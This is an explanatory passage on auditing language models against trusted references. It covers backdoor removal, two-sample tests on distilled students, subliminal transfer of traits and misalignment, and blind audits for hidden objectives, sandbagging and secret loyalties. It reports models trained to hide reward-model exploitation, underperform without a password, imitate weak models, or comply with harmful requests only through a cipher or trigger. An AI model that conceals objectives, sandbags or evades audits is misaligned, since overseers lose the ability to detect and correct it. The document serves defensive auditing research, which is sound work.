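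Christiano and colleagues call such defences "mechanistic" because they rely on how the function computes its answer. They hope that similar methods could detect an AI system that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being trained, but they note that the trigger in that case is not a random input.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank can also try to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it, for example by smoothing, which means averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of an application. For outputs between −1 and 1, estimating this average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 740 queries per application.

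For the random-features key of length 20, Goldwasser and colleagues' bound requires noise with a standard deviation σ of about 154 to limit the change in output to 0.5. They also prove that smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√D to the average error, where D is the number of entries in the application and L is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with the input. With 10,000 entries, keeping this limit below 0.1 requires L to be at most about 0.000003, so the correct answer would have to be almost the same for every applicant. Less noise would preserve accuracy but might leave the backdoor working, and the bank cannot tell whether it does without knowing the key's length.

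Smoothing also assumes that most of the answers near an application are honest. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a supplier can corrupt all the answers near a chosen input. Their example is a tax authority whose supplier has hidden a list of favoured people in its fraud detector. Averaging the answers near such a person's tax return gives a stable answer, but it is still the one the supplier wanted.

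Their alternative is to query random inputs from the whole population, where the supplier can't corrupt many answers without making the model noticeably inaccurate. Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. To evaluate an application, the bank picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it, queries the model on both, and extends the line through the two answers back to the application. It repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number n of entries in the application, whereas learning the linear function would take at least about n examples.

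This method magnifies small errors. In a space with many dimensions, random points tend to lie at similar distances from the application. If the two points are 0.90 and 0.95 away and each answer is off by at most 0.01, the result can be off by 0.37. In general, the error can grow in proportion to n, and for polynomials it grows much faster.

The guarantee requires no trust in the supplier. It assumes that the model is accurate on average, which the bank can measure, and that the correct answers have a known simple form, which the supplier does not control. If these assumptions hold, the bank's result is close to the answer of a fixed clean model, whatever the supplier has planted. The bank must know enough about the correct answers to rely on their form, without being able to compute them itself with less computation.

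## A distilled student compared with its teacher

A candidate model can also differ from the reference when no supplier is malicious. A developer may distil a large model, training a smaller one on its replies, to make a service cheaper or faster. The large model (the teacher) is then the reference, and the smaller one (the student) is the candidate. Their weight files differ in size, so an auditor can't compare them number by number and has to rely mostly on the models' replies.

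### A classifier as a two-sample test

Classical two-sample tests work best on single numbers, such as the length of a reply, so the tester has to decide in advance which feature of the text to measure. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a test in which a classifier learns the useful features from the data:

1. Collect equal numbers of replies from the two models and label each reply with its source.
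2. Shuffle the labelled replies and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with one half.

If the models are identical, the labels have nothing to do with the replies, and each prediction on the test part is right with probability one half. The number of correct predictions among n test items then follows a binomial distribution. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). At the 5% level, the test therefore reports a difference when the accuracy exceeds

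1/2 + 1.645 / (2√n).

With 2,000 test items, this threshold is 51.8%.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power at the 5% level is

Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a true accuracy of 51% and 2,000 test items, the power is only about 23%. Raising it to 80% takes about 15,500 test items.

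The tester must also decide how many of the replies to use for training. More training data can raise ε, but it leaves fewer items for the test. More flexible classifiers can find more complicated differences but need more training data. Large differences are easy to detect even with a simple classifier. In one experiment, a network with 20 hidden units separated conference papers on different topics in essentially every repetition, with test sets of only 138 to 394 papers.

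A positive result also helps explain the difference. The tester can read the replies that the classifier labelled correctly with the most confidence and look for what they have in common.

### What a score near one half means

The best possible classifier labels each reply with the model that was more likely to have written it. Its accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance, the same limit as in a single round of the distinguishing game. Real classifiers are usually less accurate, so if a classifier's true accuracy is *a*, the distance is at least 2*a* − 1. That is 0.02 for an accuracy of 51% and 0.20 for 60%.

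This gives only a lower bound on the distance. A classifier with a true accuracy of 50% puts no upper limit on it, because the classifier may have had too few training examples or a design that ignores the features that differ. Its training may also have failed, leaving it to give every reply the same label, which yields exactly 50% on a balanced test set. With the undetectable watermark, every feasible classifier that lacks the key would score close to 50% on long replies, even though the distance is almost 1.

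A tester can check for some of these problems by running the same procedure on two models known to differ, such as the teacher and the student before distillation. If the classifier can't separate those two, its failure to separate the teacher from the distilled student is weak evidence that they are equivalent. A classifier that passes this check could still miss a subtler difference.

### Two classifiers, two verdicts

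Hasan applied this kind of test to two teacher–student pairs. The teachers were 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama, and the students were a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion. Hasan wrote 5,000 prompts from templates in ten categories, including coding, summarising, safety-related requests and conflicting instructions. The students trained on the teachers' replies to 4,000 of them, and Hasan used the other 1,000 for evaluation.

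The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. To measure similarity, Hasan converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed the cosine of the angle between the teacher's and student's lists. Identical replies score 1. The classifiers were built on DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller language models, and received both the prompt and the reply. Their accuracies below are averages over three training runs.

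| Student | Similarity to teacher | DistilBERT accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before distillation | 0.788 | 0.778 | 0.584 |
| Qwen, distilled | 0.862 | 0.598 | 0.553 |
| Llama, before distillation | 0.814 | 0.649 | 0.657 |
| Llama, distilled | 0.874 | 0.545 | 0.499 |

Distillation made both students more similar to their teachers and harder to tell apart from them. But the distilled Llama student clearly passes the test when RoBERTa is the classifier (49.9% accuracy) and narrowly fails when DistilBERT is (54.5%). The 5% significance threshold is 54.1% if there were about 400 test items. Hasan does not state the number, but the accuracies by category fit that total.

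RoBERTa's result probably means that the classifier failed. Its accuracy varied by only 0.001 across the three runs, whereas the accuracy of random guessing on 400 items would typically vary by about 0.025. RoBERTa most likely gave almost every reply the same label. For the distilled Llama student, its accuracy was exactly 0.500 in seven of the ten categories, which suggests the same problem. In a category of 40 items, random guessing would give exactly 0.500 only about one time in eight.

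RoBERTa's training was also unreliable on the Qwen student before distillation. Its accuracy at telling the student from its teacher had a standard deviation of 0.119 across runs, although the models and their replies were the same each time. DistilBERT separated the same pair with an accuracy of 0.778. A tester who tried only RoBERTa, with an unlucky seed, might have concluded that the undistilled student was indistinguishable from a teacher six times its size.

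### What the bounded definition allows an auditor to claim

Hasan calls a student (ε, q, t, 𝔸)-behaviourally indistinguishable from its teacher if no tester in the class 𝔸, limited to q queries and a computing budget t, has an advantage greater than ε. The largest advantage any classifier achieved was 0.045 for the distilled Llama student and 0.098 for the distilled Qwen student. If ε is 0.05, the Qwen result is evidence against indistinguishability. The Llama result is compatible with indistinguishability, but a better classifier could still refute it.

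The number of queries matters just as much. Each classifier judged one reply at a time, so these advantages are for q = 1. Suppose a tester collects 400 replies from one unknown model, runs DistilBERT on each and takes a majority vote. If the classifier's errors are independent and equally common for both models, an accuracy of 54.5% per reply becomes about 96% for the majority vote. An auditor who accepts a small advantage on single replies may therefore be accepting a large one for someone who uses the service every day.

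Hasan also tried a third language model as the tester, showing it a prompt with both replies and asking it to pick the teacher's. This judge, a Llama model, compared only the Qwen teacher and its student. Language models often favour whichever answer comes first, so Hasan presented each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs for which the judge chose the same reply both times. On these pairs, its accuracy was 65.8% before distillation and 58.1% afterwards, giving advantages of 0.158 and 0.081.

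This procedure removed 36% of the pairs before distillation and 47% afterwards. The judge was therefore consistent on 53% of the pairs for the distilled student, only slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing. If it had guessed on every pair that Hasan removed, its advantage over the full set would have been about 0.10 before distillation and 0.04 afterwards. The judge still detected a difference, mostly in prompts about formatting, technical subjects and coding, and in prompts with typos or other noise.

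### Similar wording and similar decisions

A high similarity score can hide a difference that matters. Hasan gives the example of a medical assistant that keeps the main answer but leaves out the warning. The paper therefore also defines a version of the game in which the tester receives only a decision extracted from each reply, such as whether the model refused.

The results for Qwen show that wording and decisions can improve at different rates. When Hasan increased the training data from 500 replies to 4,000, the similarity rose steadily from 0.834 to 0.863. The share of prompts on which teacher and student agreed about refusing or answering with caution rose from 86.1% to 87.8%, fell to 86.4%, then rose to 87.6%. Even with all the training data, they disagreed on about one prompt in eight. Choosing the prompts on which the student and teacher differed most was not consistently better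 than choosing them at random from every category.

An auditor who needs the student to make the same safety decisions as its teacher should therefore measure those decisions directly and set a margin for them. The templates also resemble each other, and the evaluation prompts came from the same ten categories as the training prompts, so Hasan's scores do not cover behaviour outside those categories.

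### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can change a student's behaviour on topics unrelated to its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue short sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked this student about its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than before the fine-tuning.

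Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version *Nature* published in April 2026. Students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favourite. The effect also appeared when the training data was computer code.

Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, to generate number sequences. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. They repeated the experiment with step-by-step solutions to maths problems, keeping only correct solutions that showed no sign of misalignment. The student again gave harmful answers, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

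Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed an obvious clue by reading many of the examples and asking language models to identify the hidden trait. Neither method reliably detected the trait. They call the effect subliminal learning because the trait passes through data whose meaning is unrelated to it.

The reference here is the original model, and the candidate is the copy fine-tuned on numbers. An auditor who compared only their number sequences would learn nothing about the candidate's favourite animal or whether it gives harmful advice. Asking each model about animals 20 times, independently, would be enough to find the preference in most cases. If the candidate names its favourite animal in 60% of answers and the reference names that animal in 12%, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference about nine times out of ten. Ordinary black-box testing therefore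 works here only if the auditor thinks to ask about a subject that never appears in the training data.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student then takes one small gradient step to match the teacher's output on some input x. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on x with respect to its weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. If the student minimises half the squared difference with step size η, its weights change by

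ηJᵀJΔ.

The inner product of this change with the teacher's own change is

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever JΔ is not zero. The input x can be a number sequence, random noise or anything else. If the teacher's change was itself a gradient step towards some trait, the student's step also improves its performance on that trait or leaves it the same, to first order.

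In a simple example, the teacher and student each have two weights, a and b, that start at 1. Each model's answer to a number prompt is a, and its score on the trait is a + b. Training the teacher on the trait raises both weights to 1.1, so its trait score rises from 2 to 2.2 and its answer to the number prompt rises from 1 to 1.1. Training the student to match that answer raises its a to 1.1 and leaves b at 1. The student's trait score rises by 0.1 to 2.1, half the teacher's gain, although it never trained on the trait.

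The same training could have the opposite effect on a model with a different internal arrangement. If the trait score were 2 + b − a, raising a to 1.1 would lower the score to 1.9. The theorem therefore requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

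The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher only on the digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

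Over 100 runs, the students identified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, with a range of 26% to 76%, compared with 10% for guessing. The training steps pointed only slightly towards better digit reading, with an average cosine of 0.0075 between the two gradients, but they did so on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%.

Removing it had no visible effect on how closely the students matched the teacher's spare outputs. A tester who compared those outputs on noise images would therefore have scored both groups of students about the same, although only one group could read digits.

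Li, Ying and colleagues analysed the same kind of network in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). In their derivation, the number of spare outputs limits how much of the task can pass to the student, and random noise transfers more than structured images because it activates more of the network. They also found that transfer in this setting requires a shared starting point.

### The dispute over how it works

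The theorem does not explain which features of a number sequence carry a language model's preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier proposals. Zur and colleagues suggested that some number tokens are linked to animal names, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still transferred without those tokens, and traced the transfer to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next numbers.

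Blank and colleagues argue that most of the effect comes from a single steering vector, a direction in a model's activations that changes the model's behaviour in a consistent way when added to them. They measured the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by the instruction to love an animal. When they removed the direction of this shift while the teacher was writing numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. Replacing the corresponding direction in a trained student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

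This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that a preference for an animal generally did not pass to the student if that animal's vector could not change the original model's preferences. They note that the vector does not account for the whole effect in Qwen and that transfer was much weaker in one version of Gemma.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* offers further evidence that transfer involves details specific to one model's weights. In its experiments, adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased transfer by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama.

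Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on an unusual training method. In LoRA, a setting called the rank limits how complex a change the added weights can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimiser that scales each weight's step separately.

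The peak at middle ranks depended largely on the training settings. Lawrence Feng (2026) reproduced it in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* using the same learning rate for every rank. When Feng chose a suitable rate for each rank and supplied more data, the trait transferred at every rank and with full fine-tuning. The higher ranks and full fine-tuning needed many more distinct number sequences, up to a million in some experiments. Repeating the original 10,000 sequences helped less than adding new ones.

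*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports subliminal learning with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, so an auditor can't rule it out just because the developer avoided LoRA or a particular optimiser.

### Does the student need the same ancestor?

Tang and colleagues also challenged the idea that teacher and student must share a starting point. They trained many students on number sequences from teachers with different histories and compared each with control students, whose teacher had no induced preference. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase in the runs where this happened. Pythia and OLMo are families of openly published models.

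| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

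Transfer between unrelated models was usually weak, but it was far more common than chance would explain. For Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and data order, 5,010 students exceeded every control, and chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586. In one of those runs, the probability of the target animal rose by 61 percentage points. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees movement towards the teacher under a given condition but doesn't rule out transfer in other cases.

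Most of these experiments used models with only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text. The results show that transfer does not require a shared ancestor, but these limits make them a poor guide to how strongly unrelated commercial models would affect each other.

Students can also learn from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token, which many developers use in distillation. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text, screened it for references to the target animal, and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities at each position. A preference for bears transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 pairs, it transferred more strongly than from a teacher made from the student's own base model. This happened partly because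 the teacher's probabilities gave more weight to animal names, even though the text didn't mention bears. Excluding those names from training greatly reduced the transfer.

Ordinary prose can also transfer a trait between model families. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reports that, under certain conditions, normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin. In such cases the transfer may depend partly on meaning, because filtered prose can still contain faint associations with the subject. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used stricter controls and still found transfer through paraphrases in which keyword analysis detected no trace of the trait.

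The change in the teacher is not cryptographically hidden in its number sequences. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number at the start of a reply. These artificial sequences retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. With enough data, an auditor could use a two-sample test to detect such a difference in frequencies. The auditor would then know that the teacher's numbers had changed, but not that the change involved a favourite animal or harmful advice.

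### How a transferred trait can escape a test

Even an auditor who knows which trait to look for can miss it by using the wrong system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. That prompt became an unintended trigger for the trait. At one LoRA rank, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default one.

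A tester who sees only sampled answers can also miss a trait in its early stages. Feng followed one student through full fine-tuning and measured both how often it answered "cat" and the probability it assigned to that word. The probability rose smoothly from the beginning, but the student almost never gave the answer for about a thousand steps. Feng's sampling method excluded unlikely words, so "cat" could not appear until its probability passed a cut-off. A tester with access to token probabilities could have detected the change much earlier.

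The student may also acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students of teachers with a favourite colour often became more likely to choose similar colours. Nief and colleagues noticed that some students of wolf-loving teachers named the wolverine, which their automatic check for the word "wolf" handled poorly. An auditor who checks only for the teacher's exact preference may therefore underestimate or misidentify the transfer.

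Traits can pass from text to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used number sequences from a teacher with a favourite animal to train students that handle both text and images. When the students interpreted prompts for an image generator, it drew that animal more often than it did with the original model. They also developed a method that identified the trait from the weights of nearly every student, including students whose trait did not appear in the images.

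An auditor needs more than a developer's assurance that the training data contained only harmless numbers, or only correct solutions, before extending an approval to the student. The auditor also needs to know which model produced the data, what instructions and training that model had received, and whether it shares an ancestor with the student. If the teacher is misaligned, the auditor has reason to test the student well outside the subjects in its training data, especially if the two models share an ancestor.

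Such records can be wrong. While preparing their experiments, Tang and colleagues discovered that a set of published Pythia models, supposedly trained from different initial weights, had started from the same ones. They had to train new models before they could test whether sharing initial weights mattered.

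## A fine-tuned model with a hidden objective

Training records can be wrong, so an auditor may have to look for unwanted traits in the finished model. Researchers test how well this works by planting a trait in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a widely imitated audit of this kind that Marks and colleagues ran in March 2025.

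### The blind audit

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues gave a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and trained it to exploit them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these beliefs. One is that reward models give recipes higher ratings for including chocolate, even when it is completely out of place. Another is that they give answers higher ratings for putting a country's population in brackets. Further training taught the language model to hide what it had learned.

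A tester who found chocolate in a curry recipe could easily take it for an ordinary mistake. Most of the odd answers are harmless individually, but an auditor would want to know that the model's objective is to get a high score rather than to help the user.

Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective and that asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret.

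So a hidden objective can withstand questioning and still be recoverable from the model's internals. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. With so few teams, we also can't separate the effect of access from skill or luck. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, that team would still be the one with the least access one time in four. The teams examined only a model with a hidden objective, so the experiment didn't measure how often they would wrongly report one in an ordinary model.

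Unlike human auditors, who can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, software agents can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language-model agent that repeated this audit with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective in only 13% of runs, and it tended to fix on early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

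### Weak models and models that pretend to be weak

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added ordinary models to the game. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team at AISI prepared five models. Two of them scored badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the red team prove that these models still had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

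A blue team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. It had the weights of all five and could compare each with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be benign. The team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when it could. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Confidence without training access | Confidence with training access |
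|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would have averaged two and a half. After the first phase, it recommended deploying only Cedar. Cedar had learned to imitate the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, so its mistakes looked like those of a weak model. The team had relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, but many prompts improved benign models as much as sandbagging ones. A deception probe gave raised scores on Cedar, but double negatives also raised its scores on a benign model, and the team did not trust it enough to act on it.

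Training worked better. The blue team fine-tuned some of the models on a single correct solution to a test question, and Cedar's scores rose sharply across tasks. The team ran out of time to try this on Yew or on Oak's weak task. A later check on Oak's task found a gain of about 35 percentage points. The same training also raised benign Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 points, which kept the team suspicious of Baobab. One-example training was more reliable at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. The method also assumes that the model responds normally to training, which a malicious supplier can in principle prevent, as the network made of three copies showed.

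Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that pass their input on unchanged, so it computed exactly the same function as the trusted model the team already had. Because Yew had so many weights, the team expected it to perform better and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones. Running both models on the same text and comparing their token probabilities would have shown that they matched, but the rules forbade the team from working out which original a model came from.

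That rule made the game harder than most audits of a fine-tuned model. On the tasks that counted, a benign model could score at most five points below its original, while a sandbagging model had to score at least ten points lower without its password on at least one task. Comparing each model with its original would therefore have nearly revealed which models were sandbagging. In an ordinary audit, a drop in scores would be harder to interpret. Fine-tuning had lowered Baobab's and Maple's scores on a hacking task by about ten points, and the red team excluded that task for those two models because it could not easily rule out sandbagging.

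Taylor and colleagues point out that they cannot estimate detection rates from a single blue team and ten models, including those from a trial game. In the trial game, which used simpler models, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and did not flag any benign models.

### Detection rates by type of access

AuditBench has enough models to measure such rates. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two kinds of training data with two kinds of training against confessing, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

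The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The best tool, also black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. Having the model under investigation write the user's side of a conversation gave 53.2%, and making it continue an answer that the auditor had started gave 51.6%. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also got their best results by starting the model's answer for it. An ordinary chat window offers none of these options, so what a tester can do with black-box access varies.

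Tools that read or changed the activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four points. The agent's poor use of what the tools found was part of the problem. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

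In one AuditBench behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in conversation. When the second model helped it sample the user's side, the target generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training against confession. In this case, a black-box method exposed a trigger that the auditor had not thought of.

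Every AuditBench model has an implanted behaviour, so these rates do not include false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) suggests that false alarms can be common. In its test, a blind auditor read answers from a Llama model with no added quirk. When the model's prompt forbade it to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded only 8% of the time that there was no quirk. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time. Its usual mistake was to report a vague goal of maximising user engagement.

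Audits by people can do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of two benign models. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits rarely separated narrowly fine-tuned models from their baselines unless the auditors knew what to look for.

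### What fine-tuning leaves behind

An auditor who has the original model can subtract it from the fine-tuned one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as giving risky financial advice:

1. They ran both models on the first few words of 10,000 random web texts.
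2. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences.
3. They translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions.

The web texts were not chosen for their relevance to the fine-tuning, but the words and answers often revealed its subject. An agent given these results and allowed five questions to each model identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats through training on number sequences. The agent found this preference without asking the model anything, whereas an auditor in the subliminal learning tests had to think of asking about animals.

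These traces are probably a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its loss by slightly activating its representation of cakes on every input. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, their agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. High detection rates on narrow fine-tunes are therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work on a commercial model trained for many purposes at once.

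A model's next-token probabilities can retain a signal after its average activations have lost it. Kocher and colleagues compared these probabilities in the original and fine-tuned models on about 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, then ranked tokens by how often they appeared in these lists. This method worked better than the activation method at every level of mixing they tried, and it does not require access to the model's internals.

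Kocher and colleagues also applied the method to an open replica of Marks and colleagues' model. "AI" ranked first, and "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin" were near the top. The words related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs, but they could match words to beliefs only because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without that list would still have to discover what the model believed about chocolate, though seeing the word would at least suggest asking for recipes.

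*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) gives a clearer example of a difference that does not show up in sampled replies. One model in the paper mentioned whales in 94% of its answers when a trigger was present and in none otherwise. A tester reading replies to ordinary prompts would have seen no mention of whales, but comparing next-token probabilities on ordinary text still ranked "whale" first among more than 72,000 words.

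They also trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with only normal answers. The controls showed that some apparent detections were not evidence of a backdoor. For a model that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, the comparison of weights ranked words such as "unethical" and "illegal" highly. In one version of the experiment, these words ranked just as high for the control, which always refused. The words showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

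### Choosing a comparison for an approved fine-tune

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much several kinds of evidence help detect malicious fine-tuning, in the setting closest to an approval decision. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could be given access to the original model, the fine-tuned model and the training data. It audited eight malicious fine-tunes and five benign ones 20 times each and gave every audit a risk score. The table shows the share of malicious fine-tunes it caught when the score cut-off allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of the benign audits.

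| Evidence available to the agent | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions, training data and standard requests | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The same, with requests adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including data summaries and code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

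The agent did barely better than chance when it questioned both models freely, even though it could compare their answers. Access to the training data helped because the agent could use it to work out what to ask. For example, a model that answers harmful requests only when they are written in a cipher seems safe until somebody uses that cipher, and the agent could learn the cipher from the training examples.

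The 1% column is fragile because there were only 100 benign audits, so one more or one fewer false alarm would move the cut-off. The agent with every tool except code execution caught 4.2% at that cut-off and 59.5% at the looser one. Some false alarms also had a real cause, such as a benign fine-tune on a language with little training data that occasionally complied with harmful requests. An auditor checking whether the approval still holds would want to know about that, whatever the developer intended.

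For an approved fine-tune, the natural starting point is therefore to compare it with the exact version that the auditor approved. This isolates the change that nobody has examined, but it also hides any fault already in the approved model. If both models use the same tokens, comparing their next-token probabilities on ordinary text is a good first check because it takes little compute. If the developer provides only replies, a language model can read both models' replies and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders.

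The auditor should also ask for the training data and use it to write test prompts, rather than only inspecting it. Activations are most useful when there are no clues in the data, as with the number-sequence attack, which was the hardest of the eight for Egler and colleagues' agent to detect. Comparing activations requires the weights of both models, and subtracting one model's activations directly from the other's works only if they have the same architecture, which rules out most distilled students. Activation traces may be faint after broad fine-tuning, so the auditor then has to rely more on the data and on measuring safety decisions directly.

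The auditor needs to check the power of whichever comparison they choose. They can fine-tune a copy of the approved model to have a known unwanted behaviour, using a similar mix of data, and see whether a colleague who doesn't know the behaviour can find it. Testing a second copy with harmless training shows how often the method raises a false alarm. The first test estimates the power to detect behaviours like the planted one, but not when a supplier is trying to avoid detection. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no single comparison withstood every attempt at evasion, and cryptographic backdoors can stay hidden even from an auditor who reads all the weights.

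An auditor without access to the weights, training data or token probabilities can still run a two-sample test on sampled replies. Such tests can often detect ordinary fine-tuning, but a positive result does not show what the fine-tuning was for.

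## A served model compared with the published weights

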